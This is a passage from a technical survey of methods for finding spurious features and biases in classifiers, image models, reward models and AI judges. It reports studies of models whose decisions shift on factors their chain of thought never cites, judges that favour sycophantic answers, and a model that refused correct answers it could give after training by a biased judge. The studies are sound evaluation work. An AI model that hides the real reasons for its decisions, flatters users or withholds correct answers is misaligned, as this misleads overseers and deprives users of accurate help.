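| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
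| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as a strong correlation that neither model relies on, but it is a poor example. BERT's probability fell by more than it did for the feature in the row above, and the result was not significant largely because there were only 27 edited pairs. By their own estimate, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and their strict threshold makes the real chance lower. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether either model relies on this feature.

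The edits can also change more than the intended feature. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 NLI edits preserved the correct label. The other five changed the meaning slightly, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". A good model should respond when an edit changes the correct label, so these unintended changes could account for part of the measured effects. However, RoBERTa barely responded to the same edits for some features that BERT relied on, so unintended changes probably don't explain BERT's response to those features.

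In one published edit, about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o removed four of the ten features at once, so the change in probability can't be attributed to any one of them. The new sentence also contains a negation, "cannot", but the rule's list of negation words omits it, so the code recorded the negation as removed.

### Sentiment, toxic comments and repairs

On two sets of film reviews, the filter selected words such as "superb" and "excellent". Thirteen of the 20 features occurred often enough to test, and the final stage flagged none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, since these words express what the task measures. The result doesn't mean that BERT ignores "excellent", because the edited reviews had to keep their sentiment and other words could still reveal it.

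The final stage sometimes flags legitimate features as biases, though. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it flagged all ten candidates. The largest effect, 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would consider a good reason to call a comment toxic.

Other candidates on CivilComments were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which are much better examples of spurious features. Developers can use the rules to divide the training data into groups and retrain the model's final layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. Single-word features that passed the same statistical filter gave 68.2%.

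UNMASK's advantage depended on the repair method. One method trains a small model on the suspected features so that the main model can learn the rest. With this method, UNMASK's rules gave 66.0%, lower than the 69.3% from unfiltered single words. On MNLI, a variant of the method worked best, raising BERT's score on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

There is little evidence that testing for reliance improved the repairs. One CivilComments feature failed a stricter version of the test, in which the edit removed only that feature. Leaving that feature out of the repair raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, but this gain is smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

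### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first three stages to RewardBench2, which tests reward models with answers that people have marked as chosen or rejected. In the Focus part, 82% of answers longer than 300 words were rejected. The odds ratio of 6.4 implies that about 42% of shorter answers were rejected. In the mathematics part, answers containing "let me help you solve this step by step" were chosen unusually often.

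In the safety part, refusing a request that involved personal information had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of being chosen. The paper describes these patterns as known biases of reward models, but it did not test a reward model, so the results concern only the data. Refusal may also be the intended response to such requests. In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates reached significance. Either the data contain no such pattern, or the rules couldn't express it.

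The main limitation they acknowledge is that the rules must be executable. Code can count words or bullet points, but it can't easily detect a condescending tone or a change of topic.

### Influences missing from the stated reasoning

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches for features that affect a model's decisions but do not appear as reasons in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The paper calls such a feature an unverbalized bias. "Bias" here means any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

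For each input $x$ and concept $c$, a language model writes one version that promotes the concept, $x_c^+$, and one that plays it down or removes it, $x_c^-$. Let $D^+$ be the inputs that the target model accepts only in the first version, and $D^-$ those it accepts only in the second. The concept is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- $D^+$ and $D^-$ differ significantly in size.
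- The reasoning cites the concept as a justification in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Dismissing the concept as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating the applicant's details does not.

McNemar's test checks the first condition. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 résumés with and without a line about fluent Spanish:

| | Accepted without Spanish | Rejected without Spanish |
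|---|---|---|
| Accepted with Spanish | 600 | 90 |
| Rejected with Spanish | 50 | 260 |

The 860 unchanged decisions provide no evidence of an effect in either direction. If Spanish made no difference, random variation in the model's answers would flip decisions equally often each way. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(|D^+| - |D^-|)^2}{|D^+| + |D^-|} = \frac{(90-50)^2}{90+50} = 11.4$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.0007. The effect is 4 percentage points, because the acceptance rate rises from 65% to 69%. If the two versions came from separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the same rates would give a p-value of about 0.06. Pairing helps because both versions share everything else in the résumé. With 90 candidate concepts, however, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.00056, and even this result would miss it.

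Only 67% of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, but these intervals are wider than they need to be because the formula for them treats the two versions as separate samples.

### Hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on three yes-or-no decisions: whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. For each task, the language model o3 read 30 inputs, without seeing the target models' answers, and proposed concepts that might bias the decision. A separate check discarded 42% of the concepts, mostly because editing the inputs to vary the concept also changed something else. The researchers then tested the remaining concepts on increasingly large samples, using the Bonferroni correction and dropping concepts that had little chance of reaching significance.

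They found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some of these biases concern the same attribute, changed in different ways, such as by swapping pronouns or first names.

| Task | Model | Version accepted more often | Effect (points) | Flipped decisions whose reasoning cites the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
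| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |

Earlier work had found gender and race effects in the hiring data, but not the effects of Spanish, English proficiency or tone. The gender effects all favoured women, and the race and ethnicity effects all favoured minority groups. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this.

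One pair of loan applications shows why reading Claude's reasoning would not have revealed the problem. The applicant in both was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. Claude rejected the loan when the application described him as Caucasian, reasoning that the income was a sign of possible fraud, but approved it when the application described him as African American, reasoning that the income was strong. Both are plausible responses to an unusual application, so someone who saw only one would have little reason to suspect that ethnicity mattered.

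Even so, Arcuschin and colleagues found that on the loan task, QwQ-32B and a related model each cited in their stated reasoning about 97% of the concepts that significantly affected their decisions. Only the remaining concepts counted as unverbalized biases. Grok had few unverbalized biases partly because it mentioned demographic details so often, which means a low count does not show that a model is less biased.

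The researchers also tested the method on biases they had planted by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and either hide or state this preference. The method detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones.

The Spanish result is harder to interpret because speaking another language is also a skill, which might help any candidate a little. To check this, Arcuschin and colleagues tested four languages on four other models, with 200 résumés for each combination. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to +2 points. This suggests that the added skill is not the whole explanation and that an association with ethnicity or culture may contribute. But none of these effects remained significant after the full correction, and the control did not include QwQ-32B, the model with the original result.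 On the full set of résumés, Spanish changed Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by only 0.7 to 2.6 points, no more than mentioning a willingness to relocate did.

### Photographs with and without a cue

Editing a photograph is harder than editing a sentence, so some methods compare existing photographs instead. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) studies multimodal models, which answer questions about images. For each object, GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear near it and discards any that are part of the object or hard to detect. For each remaining thing, an object detector then ranks a collection of images by how clearly it appears.

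The researchers ask the target model whether the object is present in the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking. The cue's gap is the difference between the two rates of "yes", and they keep the cue with the largest gap. They do this separately for images that contain the object and images that don't. The table shows averages for COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object present: "yes" with cue | Object present: "yes" without cue | Object absent: "yes" with cue | Object absent: "yes" without cue |
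|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Choosing the largest gap inflates these differences. Suppose a model recognises 90% of objects regardless of the surroundings, and 20 unrelated cues remain after filtering. With 100 images at each end, the largest gap will average roughly 8 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues report that the gaps are significant compared with random rankings, but measuring the gap for each chosen cue again on new images would give a better estimate of its size.

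Ravuru and Srivastava object that such a comparison measures correlation, not the effect of the cue. For example, Llama recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but 83% of scenes in unusual settings such as warehouses. The hydrants in warehouses may also be smaller, partly hidden or of an unfamiliar design, which could explain some of the gap.

A further experiment rules out some of these explanations. Before the model processed each image, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the parts that showed the object. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35% of images with the cue and 15% of those without it. A poor view of the object can't explain this difference, because the object had been removed from both sets of images. But the two sets contained different photographs, so other objects or the shape of the deleted area could have contributed. Removing only the cue from the same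 photograph would be a more direct test.

Warning the models about misleading cues did not solve the problem. On another dataset, Qwen2-VL's recognition gap was 6.2 points with the ordinary prompt and 8.1 points when the prompt named the strongest misleading cue.

### Captions of the top-ranked images

Image search poses a different problem. If every photograph in a collection shows a person, there is no correct ranking for the query "person", and therefore no errors to study. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, instead look for features that are unusually common among the images a model ranks highest. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions. For each feature $e$, they compare its share of the top-ranked images with its share of the whole collection:

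$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

When the model AIMv2 was used to search a collection of faces for "person", captions of the top-ranked images mentioned "Asian woman" 18.7 points more often than captions in the whole collection, and "smiling" 12.3 points more often. Across all the models, 14 of 15 such shifts had the same direction in a second collection. This suggests the associations come from the models and not just from one set of photographs.

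The captioner may have biases of its own, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. Suppose the captioner mentions a smile with probability $\alpha$ when there is one and $\beta$ when there isn't. If a share $p$ of the images contain smiles, the expected share of captions that mention one is

$$\alpha p + \beta(1-p) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)p$$

Subtracting this quantity for the whole collection from the same quantity for the top-ranked images cancels the first $\beta$:

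$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{observed}}] = (\alpha - \beta)(p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{all}})$$

If the captioner mentions smiles more often when they are present than when they are absent, $\alpha - \beta$ is positive and the observed difference has the right sign on average. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10 points.

The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same among the top-ranked images as in the whole collection. This may well be false, because a model might rank clear, well-lit faces highest, and captioners probably describe those more accurately. Suppose 30% of all images show a smile but only 26% of the top-ranked ones do. If the captioner detects 60% of smiles overall and 80% among the top-ranked images, with $\beta$ at 0.1 for both, it will mention smiles in 25% of all captions and about 28% of captions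 for the top-ranked images. Smiles would then seem over-represented among the top-ranked images when they are under-represented. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three captioners, which is reassuring, but all three might describe clear photographs more accurately than others.

Random variation can also reverse a sign. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed difference is within

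$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k} + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\log\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

of its expected value, where $k$ is the number of top-ranked images and $n$ the size of the collection. With 100 top-ranked images out of 2,000 and $\delta$ = 0.05, this margin is 15 points. Only two of the 15 shifts were larger, so the second collection is better evidence for the others than the theorem is.

A test with a planted feature gives stronger evidence of reliance. The researchers took a set of photographs of televisions, turned a random half of them grey, and searched the set for "expensive". None of the 20 top-ranked images was grey. Because the half was random, differences between the televisions are very unlikely to explain this result.

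### What the proposer leaves out

All four methods miss biases that the proposing model doesn't think of or can't put into words. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Unlike BiasScope, a search for biases in AI judges, their method doesn't need a list of known biases to start from, but it still tests only what o3 suggests after reading 30 inputs. Users can add their own candidates, but this helps only if they already suspect a bias.

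The later steps narrow the search further. SpurLens drops cues such as sunlight because an object detector can't find them reliably. SPELUNKA draws its candidates from captions, so it depends less on a model's guesses about what might matter. But it uses phrases of at most two words and ignores any that appear fewer than ten times. Captions are also unlikely to include a slight difference in contrast between images from two hospitals' scanners.

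Different language models tend to suggest similar biases. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, eight of the final ten features were the same. Hosseini and colleagues also found substantial overlap between the cues proposed by GPT-4 and by other models such as Gemini. Both teams present this overlap as evidence that their results don't depend on the choice of model. It also suggests that a second model will often miss the same biases as the first, which would limit the benefit of using several.

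## Biases in reward models and AI judges

Developers use reward models and AI judges to train and rank other models, so a bias in one of these systems affects those models as well as the system's own answers.

A reward model reads a question $Q$ and an answer $R$ and outputs a score $r(Q,R)$. Its training data are pairs of answers for which somebody recorded which one a person preferred. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $R_1$ to $R_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

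$$P(R_1 \succ R_2) = \sigma\big(r(Q,R_1) - r(Q,R_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make the recorded choices between answers as likely as possible. Developers can then train a language model to write answers that score highly. An AI judge is a language model that reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Researchers rank models by how often their answers win.

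Suppose a reward model gives the longer of two otherwise equal answers a score 0.1 higher. By the formula, people would choose that answer 52.5% of the time. But a language model trained to maximise the score gains by writing the longer answer every time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the human data.

A judge's other faults can also spread to the model it trains. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a model that refused to give correct answers it was capable of producing, because the judge that supplied its rewards had rated answers of that kind as doubtful. Using several judges didn't help, since they rated those answers the same way.

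### Human preference as the standard

In NLI, a tester can compare a model's answer with a correct label, and most definitions of "spurious" assume that such a label exists. A reward model, however, is meant to predict what people prefer, so if it favours long answers with bullet points, that may be a fault or it may accurately reflect people's tastes.

People's choices are also an imperfect standard. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) cites work in which training made answers more convincing to people but no more accurate. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would still reward such answers.

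Length is an especially difficult case because it often correlates with something people want. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's perceived quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as consistency and doesn't depend on length, while information mass is the amount of information in the answer and generally grows with length. A judge that prefers longer answers may therefore be responding to the extra information.

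### Measuring five known biases

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models' preferences with people's on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting everything twice to have GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

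Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version of pair $i$ with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. With $N$ pairs, the two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

If a model chooses the longer answer in half of the pairs and people choose it in the other half, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

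The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. They preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs, about the same rate as people. Without the human votes, this would have looked like the worst of the five biases. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

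The skews are better evidence than the 39.4%, because the human votes were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting at random would average 75%, and the actual rate was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so the majority vote on any one of those pairs is weak evidence of which answer people prefer. A perfect reward model would disagree with random votes half the time. Random votes would push the human skew towards 50%, so they can't explain why people chose the longer answer in only a third of pairs. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but three of the researchers annotated that feature themselves.

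To find where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that the models learn such imbalances and exaggerate them. This may explain why the models favor these features, but it doesn't explain well where their preferences differ from people's, since list formatting had a larger imbalance than jargon but the lowest miscalibration of all the features.

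Retraining gives more direct evidence that the data matter. The researchers added training pairs in which the rejected answer showed one of the features. The average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of that improvement came from jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not been overrating. Rises of that size could be due to chance.

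Corrections for length bias can overshoot in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models preferred correct answers to incorrect ones on school mathematics questions. The correct answer came in a concise version of about 170 words and a verbose one of about 480. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose it less often when it was verbose. They sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one, which is an error regardless of whether people like long answers.

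### Mining a judge's mistakes

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, also use correctness as the standard, but they search for biases that nobody has named. They start with a list of seven known biases, such as deference to authority, and run this loop up to four times:

1. A "teacher" language model takes the worse answer in each pair of a dataset and rewrites it to show a bias picked at random from the list.
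2. The judge chooses between the better answer and the rewritten one and explains its choice. When it is wrong, it has to elaborate on its mistaken reasoning, which tends to expose more errors.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
4. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with one correct and one subtly incorrect answer. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the list.

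The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. On average, the rewritten answers raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points.

The last step accepts any rise in the error rate. For the judge Qwen3-8B, a candidate called "moral licensing" passed by raising the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. In later rounds, the error rate on the unedited pairs was also 37.1%. Some of the accepted biases are therefore probably noise, and the number found is a poor measure of how biased a judge is.

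The names can also be hard to interpret. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes both a bias towards complex answers and a bias towards simple ones. The judge may favour each on different kinds of question, or the teacher may just be describing individual mistakes.

Lai and colleagues checked whether the rewritten answers won only because they were longer. They cut the answers back to roughly their original length and tested two judges on RewardBench, a broader set of answer pairs.

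| Judge | Error rate, original answers | Rewritten | Rewritten, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

They conclude that length is not the key factor, since error rates stayed above the original ones even after the answers were cut. But cutting the answers removed most of the increase in errors. It may also have removed the biased passages, so the test doesn't separate their effect from that of length.

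When the search started from five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, it found almost no new social biases. Lai and colleagues suggest that judges are largely unaffected by such biases. But JudgeBench is poorly suited to testing this, because its questions concern knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Arcuschin and colleagues found gender and ethnicity effects when language models assessed job and loan applications.

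Lai and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They rewrote each wrong answer in JudgeBench in ten ways, using biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 6,200 resulting pairs of answers, they kept the 1,341 that another model, Qwen3-32B, misjudged in either order. Human reviewers removed 163 pairs whose answers had the same outcome, leaving 1,178.

| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
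|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Random guessing would give 50%. None of the five models tested is at the current frontier. The average rise of 25.9 points reflects both the biases and the choice to keep only the pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong, the kind of selection that Bowman and Dahl object to. Applying the same filter to the original JudgeBench pairs would show how much of the rise comes from selection.

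### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for features of chatbot answers that AI judges and people value differently. They left out questions with a correct answer and used 27,734 pairs of answers from three collections of human preferences. The judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

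They first converted each answer into an embedding and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The result $x$ represents how the two answers differ, but its 1,536 numbers have no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each $x$ from a few items in a shared dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction the network learns, and $a_j$ is the amount of it in a given pair. Training allows only about four of the 32 amounts to be nonzero in a typical pair, so each direction tends to capture one recognisable difference, such as answering a request versus refusing it.

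GPT-5.1 described each direction after reading the five pairs where that direction was strongest. A second model then used the description to judge which answer in each of 100 other pairs showed the feature more. The descriptions of 18 directions passed this check, compared with 4 for principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't limit how many directions each pair uses.

To measure how much a feature matters, Wedgwood and colleagues fitted

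$$\Pr(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma L)$$

where $D$ is 1 if the first answer shows more of the feature and 0 if the second does, and $L$ is the difference in length. They calculated how much the probability of winning changes when $D$ goes from 0 to 1, and compared the results for judges and people.

All three judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, while people preferred the opposite. GPT-5.1 and Claude were also about six points less favourable than people towards answers that comply with harmful requests. Many developers would want that difference, so a gap between judges and people isn't always a fault.

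One bias in the study needs no human standard. Claude chose whichever answer came second in 61.2% of pairs, although the order was random.

The features leave much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. A model that used all 32 features to predict a judge's choices scored between 0.61 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks trained directly on the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but few of their features had descriptions that passed the check. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't edit any answers, so a feature may predict the judges' choices only because it accompanies something else that affects them.

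On legal and academic advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 seemed to dislike comments that recommended outside resources. It agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of these pairs of comments, compared with about 70% in the main dataset. Guessing would give 50%, so either it tends to prefer the comments they don't or something is wrong with the labels. The legal findings are hard to rely on until someone rules out a labeling problem.

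### Explanations that survive two edits

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read two answers that a reward model has scored and list behaviours that might explain the difference, such as restating an equation before solving it. An editing model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. The method then trains the explainer further on these results to produce explanations that pass both tests.

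For one reward model, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o. A change of any size counts, so about 25% would pass if the edits moved scores up or down at random.

An explanation can also pass a test because the edit changed something other than the feature being tested. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring answer said confusingly that cattle have wings but cannot naturally fly. To test whether the reward model gives direct answers higher scores, the editor added a plain statement that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also made the answer more clearly correct, which could explain the increase.

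He and colleagues treat a behaviour as a potential bias if it passes both tests and the reward model disagrees with the human preference on the original pair. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the candidates. This method identified six biases from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished language and overly decisive wording.

The second condition is weaker than it sounds, because the disagreement is about the whole answer, not the behaviour. Suppose a person prefers a correct answer in one dense paragraph to a wrong answer in clear steps, and the reward model prefers the wrong one. "Uses clear steps" could meet both conditions and count as a potential bias, even though the person also likes clear steps. Only the final filter could remove it.

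He and colleagues also retrained reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer showed one of the biases. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial cues rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases.

Wang and colleagues replace the human with a stronger AI judge. Their method proposes features, tests them on edited answers and refines the most promising ones. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, which would be a fault by almost any standard. However, the method can't detect a bias that Claude shares.

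### A longer answer that is also more complete

Suppose a judge compares two correct answers to the question of whether cooked rice can be frozen. The first is "Yes, for about a month." The second adds that the rice should be cooled quickly and reheated until steaming, and the judge prefers this longer answer. The table shows how each standard applies to that preference. It includes the definition in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), under which a judge is biased if its scores change systematically when only irrelevant surface features change.

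| Source | Ground for calling a preference a bias | The judge's preference for the longer rice answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Most people choose the other answer | A bias only if most people prefer the short answer |
| Lai and colleagues | It makes the judge choose wrong answers more often | No verdict, because both answers are correct |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Judges value a feature differently from people across many pairs | Depends on how much people value completeness in general |
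| He and colleagues | Both edits change the score as predicted, and a person preferred the other answer | A candidate if the person preferred the short answer |
| Wang and colleagues | A stronger AI judge dislikes the feature | Not a bias if that judge also likes completeness |
| *Inside the Unfair Judge* | The score changes although the meaning doesn't | Not a bias, because the advice adds meaning |

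Some of these standards are also hard to apply because it is difficult to change an answer's length without changing anything else. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the original answer says that regular exercise improves health. The longer version, which was supposed to differ only in length, also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. If a judge prefers the longer version, the reason may be the added detail rather than the length.

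A tester could separate the effect of length from that of content by padding the short rice answer with repetition until it is as long as the complete one. A judge is rewarding length itself if it prefers the padded answer to the short one, and responding to content if it prefers the complete answer to the padded one. The same judge can do both, and it is difficult to correct its preference for length without damaging its response to content. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators preferred the longer answer.

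## What automatic discovery cannot detect

An automatic search can find features that predict a label or accompany a model's errors. Deciding which of them are spurious takes information that the inputs and labels may not contain. The argument has four steps:

1. Two different worlds can produce exactly the same inputs and labels, although shape is the core feature in one and background in the other.
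2. A procedure that uses only the inputs and labels must give the same answer in both worlds.
3. The correct answers differ, so the procedure is wrong in at least one world.
4. To be right, it needs information or an assumption from outside the data, and the assumption has to fit the world it is in.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with coloured handwritten digits, where colour takes the place of the background. It defines a label's core features as its direct causes, because the relation between causes and label should stay the same across data sources.

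Suppose two sources each supply 5,000 images. In the first case, shape is the core feature and matches the label 75% of the time, while colour matches the label in 80% of the images from source A and 90% of those from source B. In the second, colour is the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time, while shape matches the label in 80% of the images from source A and 70% of those from source B.

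| What matches the label | All images, either world | Shape core, source A | Shape core, source B | Colour core, source A | Colour core, source B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| Shape only | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| Colour only | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
| Neither | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |

If nobody records the sources, an auditor has only the "all images" column, which is the same in both worlds. More images would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

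Lin and colleagues prove that whenever data pooled from several sources has core and spurious features, another process could have produced the same data with at least one of those spurious features as a core feature.

Despite the theorem, a search can still list both shape and colour as candidates and leave the choice to a person. A tester can also find out which one a model uses, by editing images or studying the model's internal state, but this doesn't settle whether the model should use it.

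### Information that restores the distinction

In the example, recording the source of each image is enough to identify the core feature, assuming that core features are the stable ones. If shape matches the label equally often in both sources and colour does not, shape is core.

Lin and colleagues generalise this to any extra variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place. Let $Y$ be the label, $X_v$ the core features, $X_s$ any one spurious feature, and $\rho(Z)$ a way of sorting examples into groups by $Z$. As before, $H$ measures uncertainty. Their method needs two conditions:

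$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every grouping}$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for some grouping}$$

The first condition means that, once we know the core features, also knowing the group doesn't help predict the label. The second means that each spurious feature's relation to the label changes between some groups. Under some further assumptions, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the method to pick out exactly the core features.

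A grouping computed from the inputs and labels cannot replace $Z$. If the grouping can depend on the label, it could put every positive example in one group and every negative example in the other. The group would then determine the label, so even the core features would fail the first condition.

They tested the method on celebrity photographs in which gender was a spurious cue for smiling. Accuracy on the worst test set was 47.6% both with ordinary training and when $Z$ was a single recorded attribute. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, none of which was gender. A method that grouped the images by gender reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which smiling probably makes more noticeable, so it may break the first condition. The method can evidently help even when the conditions hold only roughly.

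### The assumption behind each method

Most discovery methods rely on an unstated outside assumption. The table sorts the main methods by the assumption each relies on most, although many combine several assumptions.

| Assumption | Examples | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Another dataset lacks the bias | Comparing important words in film and restaurant reviews; testing at another hospital | Both datasets have the bias |
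| Somebody recorded the relevant attribute | G-AUDIT, ShortKit-ML, ZIN | Nobody recorded it |
| A person or language model can recognise a spurious feature | Salient ImageNet, UNMASK, SpurLens | The feature is unfamiliar or hard to describe |
| Models learn biases first, so the exceptions appear as errors | Domino, B2T, environment inference | The core feature is easier to learn, or there are no exceptions |

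According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a common strategy is to look for unusual model behaviour on a set of reference images. But this behaviour may be a valid response to a rare clinical sign, so an expert still has to judge it.

People who judge correlations by common sense can also accept too many. *Common-Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (2024) sorts correlations found in image descriptions into benign ones, such as waves with the ocean, and spurious ones, such as eyeglasses with gender. It also reports a link between receding hairlines and grey hair, which agrees with common sense but isn't robust. Most people would probably accept that correlation, but a model that relied on it would make mistakes about young men with receding hairlines.

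### When the core feature is the easier one

The idea that models learn biases first is attractive because it requires no records and no human judgement. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use it to reconstruct missing sources, which they call environments:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training examples into two groups so that the same output from the reference model goes with different labels in each group.
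3. Train a new model on features whose relation to the label is the same in both groups.

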